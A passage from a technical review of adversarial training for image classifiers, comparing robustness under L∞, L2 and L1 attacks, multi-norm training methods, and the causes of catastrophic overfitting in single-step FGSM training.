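In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified transformer can have almost no clean or robust error. A transformer is a network that weighs parts of an image against one another. Their bound on clean error doesn't depend on the budget while the budget is below roughly the strength of the signal that identifies the class. Their bound on robust error does depend on the budget, and at a budget of half the signal strength its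 exponent is only a quarter as large. But in their data, one part of each image carries the whole signal and the rest is noise. The data have no weak, useful features for an attack to reverse, so the theory excludes the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to training one network on conflicting tasks. They train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, average their weights into a third network, and periodically restart both copies from it. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than existing methods. Part of the gain may come from the averaging, which also improves ordinary PGD training. If the balance is better, existing methods fall short of what is possible with the data, but the best attainable clean accuracy could still fall as the budget grows.

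## Training under L∞ or L2

The norm determines which features an attacker can disrupt. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, an L∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to reverse the average of the 10,000 weak features. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each feature by only 0.005, and the average still gives the right class 99.4% of the time. Training therefore has to steer a classifier away from the weak features at that L∞ budget but not at that L2 budget.

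### What each norm costs a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b has margin y(w·x + b) on an input x with label y, which is +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the attacker tries to make that change as negative as possible.

Under L∞, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The best choice is −yε·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Over all input values, the margin falls by

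$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Under L2, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The attacker reaches this limit by pointing δ opposite to yw, with δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

The table applies both formulas to two weight vectors of L2 norm 1 for a CIFAR-10 image. One vector has 3,072 equal weights of about 0.018, and the other has a single non-zero weight.

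| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | Margin lost, L∞ at 8/255 | Margin lost, L2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 55.4 | 1 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Spreading the weights makes the L∞ attack 55 times as damaging and makes no difference to the L2 attack.

This changes what a classifier should learn. Suppose feature i has mean yμᵢ, and every feature has independent normal noise with variance 1. With Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the robust accuracies are

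$$\text{L}_\infty:\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{L}_2:\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

An L2 attack with a given budget reduces a linear classifier's margin by the same amount for all weights of equal L2 norm. The best weights for clean inputs, which are proportional to μ, are therefore best at every L2 budget. Under L∞, the best weight for feature i has size proportional to |μᵢ| − ε, or zero if |μᵢ| is below ε. For example, with two features of mean 0.10 and 0.02 and ε = 8/255, L2 training weights them 5 to 1, while L∞ training gives the second feature zero weight.

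In this model, L∞ training reduces clean accuracy but L2 training does not. On real images, L2 training can also reduce clean accuracy because the noise is not equal in every direction. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy when trained at an L2 budget of 0.5.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

For a deep network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the image takes the place of the weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, define the margin m as the correct class's score minus the highest other score. To first order, an image survives an attack if

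$$m(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where p is the attacker's norm. For L∞, q is 1, and for L2, q is 2, as in the linear case. The same q gives the direction of each PGD step. Wang and colleagues write the step for every norm as one formula, in which g is the loss gradient and the power applies to each entry's magnitude while keeping its sign:

$$\alpha\,\frac{g^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

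Setting q to 1 gives the familiar L∞ step, and setting it to 2 gives the L2 step.

The survival condition is exact for a linear classifier. For a network, it is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays the same across the whole threat model. Tramèr and Boneh tested this indirectly, with an attacker who uses part of the budget in one norm and the rest in another. Against a linear classifier, mixing is never better than picking the more damaging norm. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against two norms, had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one norm and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them, so it behaved almost linearly. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was clearly not close to linear, since it resisted FGSM but not PGD.

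A guarantee that avoids the linear assumption requires a much larger margin. Yan and colleagues bound the change in margin by the product of each layer's maximum stretch and the perturbation's maximum L2 length. At the usual budgets, that length is 3.5 times as large under L∞ as under L2, so the required margin is too. The bound assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as possible, which is unlikely, and real attacks usually do less damage.

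### How robustness transfers between norms

Yan and colleagues mainly compared optimisers, but they also trained the same networks under different norms and tested each one under all of them. Their budgets were 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 (the sum of absolute changes). Their default attack was ten steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. These are the CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer ResNet trained with ordinary gradient descent. Union accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks.

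| Trained under | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| L1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| L∞ and L1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

Replacing L∞ training with L2 training raises clean accuracy by 9.0 points and accuracy under L2 attack by 7.3, but lowers accuracy under L∞ attack by 19.9. L∞ training transfers better to L2 attacks than L2 training does to L∞ attacks. Garaev and colleagues found the same pattern at smaller budgets. Part of this asymmetry comes from unequal budgets. An L2 budget of 0.5 is about as demanding as an L∞ budget of 4/255, so the L∞ attack is about twice as strong as the attacks the L2-trained network was trained on.

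The choice of saved version can reverse the ranking. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best accuracy under L∞ attack, even when they had trained it under L2. This hardly matters for the L2-trained ResNet, but it matters a great deal for a wider network, WRN-34-10:

| WRN-34-10 trained under | Version | Clean | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Best under L∞ | 80.0% | 44.1% | 57.7% |
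| L2 | Best under L∞ | 76.6% | 22.7% | 54.0% |
| L∞ | Last | 82.5% | 37.2% | 53.2% |
| L2 | Last | 87.5% | 21.5% | 62.3% |

When the selected versions are compared, networks trained under L∞ have higher clean accuracy than networks trained under L2, and are more accurate even under L2 attack. When the last versions are compared, the L2-trained networks are higher on both measures. A comparison of norms should select the version of each network by its accuracy under its own training norm, or also report the last version.

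L2 training at these budgets also gives higher clean accuracy on other datasets, though the size of the advantage varies. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet under each norm. Clean accuracy was 82.4% with L∞ and 88.8% with L2 on CIFAR-10, 58.0% and 64.2% on CIFAR-100, and 93.2% and 94.0% on SVHN. They tested each network only against attacks in the norm it was trained on, so we can't tell from the robust accuracies (52.8% for L∞ and 68.8% for L2 on CIFAR-10) which network is more robust.

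The near-total loss of accuracy under L1 attack may be specific to convolutional networks, which build features from small patches of the image. Yan and colleagues' L∞-trained ViT-B, a transformer, kept 32.6% accuracy under L1, slightly more than its 31.0% under L∞. The larger ViT-L gave almost the same result. These figures may contain errors, because the paper lists a union accuracy for the last version of ViT-B that is higher than its accuracy under L∞, which is impossible.

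Comparing norms at only one budget each makes it hard to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the budget. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on their 100-class ImageNet subset at six L∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 32/255, and six L2 budgets, from 0.59 to 18.8. They tested each network against 32 attacks of five types: L∞, L2, L1, an attack on the coefficients used in JPEG compression, and elastic deformation, which bends the image. Training used 10 attack steps, and testing used 50 or more.

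They compared L∞ training at 1/255 to 16/255 with L2 training at 1.18 to 18.8, pairing the budgets from smallest to largest. Within these pairs, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all other attacks. Against the stronger half of the attacks, training at the largest L2 budget did about as well as or better than L∞ training, even when they picked the best L∞ budget for each attack. They took this as some evidence that L2 is the better norm to train under.

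However, the pairing favours L2. In the same group's *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the L2-trained network has lower clean accuracy in each of these pairs, by 0.3 points at the smallest budgets and 6.2 at the largest. The L2 budgets are therefore effectively larger, which probably accounts for some of the extra robustness. Kang and colleagues also found that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. For example, training against large elastic deformations lowered accuracy under all the other attacks.

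*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) also reports that L∞-trained networks are weakest under L1, but the size of the effect is not reliable. The test used different attacks for each norm, such as PGD for L∞ and DeepFool for L2, and ranges of budgets with no rule for matching them across norms. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy over the norms. In the body, that figure is the drop from L∞ accuracy to the worst case, and the gap between average and worst case is 11.2 points. All ten networks come from a leaderboard for L∞ robustness, so the experiment could not compare training norms.

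### A proof that some norms conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has a strong feature that is right 95% of the time and weak features with mean 0.03y. They showed that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over two attacks, an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 (twice the weak features' mean) and an L1 attack with a budget of 2. A classifier that always gives the same answer would also average 50%.

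An L∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of a class +1 input by 0.06, which gives the weak features mean −0.03 and leaves the strong feature at +1 with probability 0.95. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of a class −1 input with a change of 2, which leaves the weak features with mean −0.03 and makes the strong feature +1 with probability 0.95. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution but have different labels, so a classifier that gets a share q of one kind right gets only 1 − q of the other right. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

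A classifier that uses only the weak features keeps 99.9% accuracy under the L1 attack, while one that uses only the strong feature drops to 0%. The ranking reverses under the L∞ attack.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1, but this rule pairs L2 with itself, not with L∞. The argument still covers L∞ and L2 at suitable budgets, because changing a single feature by 2 is also a change of 2 in the L2 norm. No classifier for this distribution can therefore average more than 50% accuracy over L∞ attacks at 0.06 and L2 attacks at 2. Tramèr and Boneh warned that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and whether real images behave this way has to be tested.

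### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments of 2019

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against several norms at once. For each training image, they computed one perturbation per norm. Their "max" method trains on whichever has the highest loss, and their "avg" method trains on all of them. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, the results were:

| Trained under | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
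|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Union accuracies were about 50%, on a dataset many researchers considered easy. If the norms did not conflict, one network could match the best single-norm network in every column, and its union accuracy could be as high as 71.8%.

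Gradient masking explains part of the shortfall. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the L∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that output zero for any pixel value below about 0.3. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel past this threshold. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can, for example by raising 25 black pixels to 0.4. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives PGD no direction for changing these pixels. Attacks that use only the network's predictions, not its gradients, exposed the weakness.

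The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. The L2 and L1 attacks used in training then failed for lack of a gradient, and the networks reached a low loss without becoming robust to either norm. Networks trained only under L2 or only under L1 did not have this problem. Their training loss was higher than that of the L∞-trained network under the same gradient attacks, but they were actually robust. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training for several norms on MNIST might need attacks that do not rely on gradients.

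Their CIFAR-10 experiment used L∞ at 4/255 and L1 at about 7.8, with no L2 attack:

| Trained under | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The conflict is much milder here. Training on both norms barely lowers clean accuracy, and union accuracy is within about five points of the 66.2% possible without a conflict. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between "max" and "avg" may be noise. Both networks classified every training image correctly under attack, which suggests that they generalised poorly and leaves open whether more data would close the gap.

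### Training for several norms at once

An attacker who can use any of three norms will pick, for each image, one that works. The matching objective adds a maximum over norms:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The "max" method and averaging both need three attacks per image. "Max" trains only on the worst attack, while averaging trains on all three and so gives the worst one less weight. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) explains that averaging usually keeps more clean accuracy but gives lower union accuracy.

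Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020, computes one candidate perturbation per norm at each step of the attack and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. MSD can therefore switch norms during an attack, whereas the "max" method compares only finished attacks.

A faster approach is to attack each batch in one randomly chosen norm. Yan and colleagues trained this way under L∞ and L1, and training their largest convolutional network took 52 hours, the same as under L∞ alone. The time saved grows with the number of attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks against 21 attacks, including blur and fog. Averaging over all the attacks took about 13 hours, and random sampling took about 40 minutes. On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy over the three norms was 53.5%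 with averaging and 53.8% with sampling, and clean accuracy was 84.6% with both. Because the robust accuracies are means, they could include a low accuracy under one norm, which would show up in union accuracy.

Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, samples only L1 and L∞ and leaves L2 out. The linear classifier shows when this is safe. An L1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight, which costs ε₁·max|wᵢ| of margin. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most max|wᵢ|·‖w‖₁, a margin large enough to survive both the L1 and the L∞ attack also survives any L2 attack with

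$$\varepsilon_2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

With an L1 budget of 12 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the guarantee holds up to an L2 budget of 0.61, which covers the usual 0.5 but not 1.5. The network that Yan and colleagues trained on L∞ and L1 fits this, as its accuracy was higher under L2 (64.9%) than under either norm it trained on.

Fine-tuning with E-AT can also give a network already trained under one norm robustness to others within a few epochs, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. But the network can lose some of its original robustness. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an L∞-trained network on L1 examples, it lost much of its L∞ robustness within one epoch, and fine-tuning with E-AT also caused a substantial loss.

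They designed a method, RAMP, to prevent this. It measures how well networks trained under each norm resist attacks in that same norm, and focuses on the two norms with the lowest accuracy. These are L∞ and L1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, but L2 can be one of them at other budgets. For each image, RAMP computes a perturbation in both norms. If the network still classifies the image correctly under the attack it already resists, an extra loss term pulls its output under the other attack towards that correct output. To preserve clean accuracy, RAMP also compares the weight updates from clean and adversarial training layer by layer, and adds the useful part of the clean update.

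### Union accuracy and its cost in clean accuracy

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, adding L1 to L∞ training has little effect on clean accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' ResNet results, it raises union accuracy from 8.1% to 40.4% and clean accuracy from 78.6% to 79.2%, while accuracy under L∞ falls by 5.0 points. Clean accuracy is 8.4 points lower than with L2 training. Jiang and Singh report 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy for RAMP on an 18-layer ResNet under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning larger networks that were already robust gave union accuracy of up to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on ImageNet.

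Jin and colleagues compared these methods at two less common sets of budgets, again using an 18-layer ResNet and AutoAttack. They added S2O, their own penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights.

| Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
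| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

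At the larger L2 budget, only 25.5% of images survive the L2 attack under E-AT, as expected from the linear argument, because E-AT never trains on L2. Tramèr and Boneh's method has 10.1 points higher union accuracy than E-AT at that budget, but 8.9 points lower clean accuracy. At the smaller budgets, RAMP has 3.7 points higher union accuracy than E-AT and only 0.9 points lower clean accuracy. In every row, union accuracy is almost equal to the lowest accuracy in any single norm, so nearly every image that survives the hardest attack also survives the others. The gains from S2O are below one point, and the table has no error bars.

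The optimiser can matter as much as the multi-norm method. On WRN-34-10, Yan and colleagues got 37.7% union accuracy with ordinary gradient descent and 37.9% with Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of each weight update across directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to tolerate small changes to its weights, gave 40.6%, and its clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary gradient descent. On ViT-B, the widely used optimiser AdamW reached 12.0% union accuracy, compared with 29.6% for ordinary gradient descent.

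Union accuracy is much lower with 100 classes. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained one network under L1 and another under L∞, and then a curve of intermediate networks between their weights. Their final model takes some layers from several points on the curve and uses a small added network, the router, to choose between them for each input. Their comparison includes ERMC, an earlier method that picks a single network from such a curve. The L∞, L2 and L1 budgets are the usual 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 for a 100-class ImageNet subset.

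| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.7% | 15.2% | 69.9% | 35.8% |
| ERMC | 55.7% | 15.9% | 67.2% | 37.5% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 18.2% | 73.6% | 39.7% |

Robust CurveMoE leads on both clean and union accuracy, but AutoAttack does not specifically target its router. Zhang and Wang also tried an L∞ attack that steers inputs to the layers specialised for L1 and makes those layers fail. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.6% under this attack, against 19.7% under the standard L∞ test. If the 14.6% is for the whole model at the same budget, the model's union accuracy is at most 14.6%, and its lead over MSD and ERMC on CIFAR-100 disappears. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy under the same attack was 38.2%, so under the same assumption its lead over ERMC would be at most 0.7 points.

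## Why FGSM training can suddenly lose its robustness

In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the network usually becomes more robust to both PGD and FGSM for several epochs. At larger budgets, it can then lose all its robustness to PGD within a single epoch, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 whose PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd epoch. Its FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone monitoring only the training attack would have seen an improvement.

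### How a single step stops finding harmful points

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation when the loss is linear throughout the box of allowed perturbations, and early in training the loss is nearly linear. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5% before the collapse.

However, FGSM training doesn't force the loss to stay linear. It lowers the loss at only one point per image, the corner of the box that the step reaches. The network can do this by becoming robust throughout the box, or by bending the loss so that it rises near the image and falls again before the corner. The table shows the loss along the FGSM step in an invented two-class example, where k is the fraction of the step taken.

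| k | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bend: 0.3 + 0.35k | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| After the bend: 0.3 + 2.4k(1 − k) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

As in the two-pixel example, the classifier makes a mistake once the loss passes 0.693. Before the bend, the full step leads to the point on the line with the highest loss, and the classifier still gets it right. After the bend, the classifier is wrong at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the step, but the full step reaches a point where the loss is as low as on the clean image. PGD with steps half as long would land on the peak of the loss.

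From then on, the training examples no longer fool the network. Training on them is much like training on clean images, so clean accuracy rises and robustness disappears. Most runs never recover, because FGSM keeps producing examples too weak for training to straighten the loss again.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the failure and argued that it explained why many earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. The failure was more likely when the attack started from the clean image or took too large a step, and with some learning-rate schedules and training lengths. One remedy was to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when it dropped. Another was to start FGSM from a random point in the box, take a step of 1.25ε, and clip the result back into the box. With random starts, they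 could train at 8/255.

They suggested that random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied, whereas plain FGSM uses only the corners of the box of allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to the corners. This version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for plain FGSM. Varied perturbations are therefore unnecessary if the attack takes enough steps to find a harmful corner.

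Their own explanation was that random starts shorten the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 1.25ε, many pixels end up short of the limit, and the typical L2 length is about 0.89 times that of a full FGSM perturbation. At 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255 gives the same length. Training with that shorter step and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.6% with random starts and 36.4% with the full FGSM step. All three figures come from runs with early stopping.

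Random starts only raise the perturbation size at which FGSM training fails. In experiments without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and training with random starts worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the network trained with random starts had 0% robust accuracy.

The length of the perturbation can't fully explain why FGSM training loses its robustness. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) used random starts but didn't clip the final perturbation to ±ε. With a step of ε, this makes the typical perturbation about 15% longer than FGSM's. If length alone mattered, training should have become less stable, but the largest budget that worked rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

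Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending of the loss through gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right], \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction throughout the box, and a value near 0 means the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. In the run that collapsed around the 23rd epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. It had been 0.85 before training began, which helps explain why FGSM works at first.

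The collapse can also happen in a small network, as it did at 10/255 in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

They then added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at 32/255, but it took about three times as long. This is better evidence than the simultaneous drop in accuracy and alignment, because they changed alignment directly. It shows that keeping the loss nearly linear can prevent the collapse, but not why the loss stops being nearly linear. The penalty may also need tuning, since all three runs with it collapsed at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism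 Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Training at a single distance

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the sudden loss of robustness to the fixed step length. FGSM training uses only perturbations of the maximum size, so the network never trains on the points between the clean image and the fully perturbed one. Kim, Lee and Lee took images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full step, tried 100 shorter steps on each, and counted how many images were misclassified after at least one of them.

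In a 200-epoch run with random starts at 8/255, such images first appeared in the same epoch in which PGD accuracy fell. They disappeared when the network temporarily recovered and returned when it collapsed permanently. Training with two-step PGD produced no such images.

Their remedy is to test a few points along the step and train on the nearest one that fools the network, or on the full step if none does. This prevented the collapse over 200 epochs. When they instead gave every image the same budget, set each epoch to the average length their method had used, training still collapsed. The length therefore had to suit each image, not just be shorter on average.

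Teymourian and colleagues call this failure epsilon overfitting. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes, including negative ones, which move the image in the opposite direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. A network that was robust at 6/255 would also be robust at 2/255, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 6/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that their collapsed network was most vulnerable to a step about 20% of the full size, or 1.6/255 at a budget of 8/255.

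They also found evidence that this pattern is a consequence of the collapse. They followed one run batch by batch, starting shortly before it failed:

| Batches | PGD-10 accuracy | Effect of FGSM steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Still robust | Long steps do more damage than short ones |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | Steps of all three tested lengths do less and less damage |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | Short steps become the most damaging |

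The network lost its robustness before short steps became more harmful than long ones. In the middle stage, the step's direction no longer worked, and changing its length would not have helped much. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' view that the step's length, not its direction, caused the problem.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with a single step of the L∞ version of DeepFool, which sets the step length separately for each image. This training also collapsed at 8/255, but over about 30 epochs. Longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones, but the steps DeepFool took shrank until they were harmless. Training can therefore collapse without a fixed step length, though a fixed length may make the collapse faster.

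### The collapse over 100 batches

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Every 100 batches, he saved the current weights and a running average of the weights. Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. These are the results for the last saved network before the collapse, the next one, and the averaged weights over the whole period:

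| | Before | 100 batches later | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

When measured more often, the cosine gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack later rose to 86%. As a warning sign, Teymourian and colleagues propose the cosine between the gradient used to make the attack and the gradient at the attacked image, which takes less computation because training already computes nearly all of both gradients. In their run, this second cosine began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

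In Pan's runs, the images with the smallest margins on clean inputs lost their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second run with a different random seed (rank correlation 0.48). *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that training on images with large gradients makes a collapse more likely, as do larger steps. Both findings fit the first-order survival condition, which is harder to meet when margins are small or gradients are large.

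**The interpolation experiment.** Pan wanted to know why training does not pull the weights back. He took 12 pairs of averaged weights w̄ and current weights w, half from before the collapse and half from after it, and tested networks on the straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At each α, he recomputed the FGSM examples and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy. For pairs taken after the collapse, moving from the averaged weights to the current ones cut PGD-10 accuracy by 69–77%, with the steep part of the fall beginning at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. Where the loss is almost flat, its gradient is close to zero, so training barely pushes the weights back towards the robust network.

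A 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it sounds, so the loss may have been less flat than Pan suggests. Pan's training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability for the correct class to about 64% instead of 100%. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below about 1.44, and a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change would cover about a sixth of the range between these two values.

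The averaged weights change slowly. Each batch contributes 0.05% of the new average, so weights from the last 100 batches make up only about 5% of it, and it is unsurprising that the average stays robust over those 100 batches. Results over longer periods are more informative. Of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in the published results of the FastAT benchmark, seven had averaged weights that stayed robust for the rest of training. In the other four, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the unaveraged weights did. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs.

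Pan proposes resetting the current weights to the average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. He combined this reset with his own training method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it.

The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. It gave 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what the benchmark gets by selecting a good saved version of the averaged weights. Continuously pulling the weights towards the average gave 0.0%. Pan explains that random weight movements cancel out in an average, but plain FGSM training keeps moving the weights in a consistent direction. The average gradually follows, so each reset restarts training from a worse network. With no limit on resets, one run triggered 68 in 100 epochs.

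This explanation makes it less likely that the collapse comes from random drift along a flat loss, at least for plain FGSM. If the weights move consistently in one direction, something in the training must be pushing them that way.

### What bends the loss

One candidate is the way the network combines features. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and varied its strength. At 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images. What happened with the patterns depended on their strength:

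- Patterns much weaker than the budget made little difference.
- Patterns about as strong as the budget made training collapse.
- Patterns much stronger than the budget gave high robust accuracy, because the network could classify robustly from the pattern alone.

In the middle case, the pattern was useful but not robust enough on its own. A PGD-trained network combined it with the image's original content. The FGSM-trained network did the same until about the eighth epoch, then collapsed and relied only on the pattern.

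The curvature of the loss rose sharply under both kinds of training shortly before that point. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved loss. PGD can find the harmful points the curvature creates, so training reduces them. FGSM misses them, and the network can rely on the easy features again without a penalty. As a control, they removed the parts of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the earlier settings.

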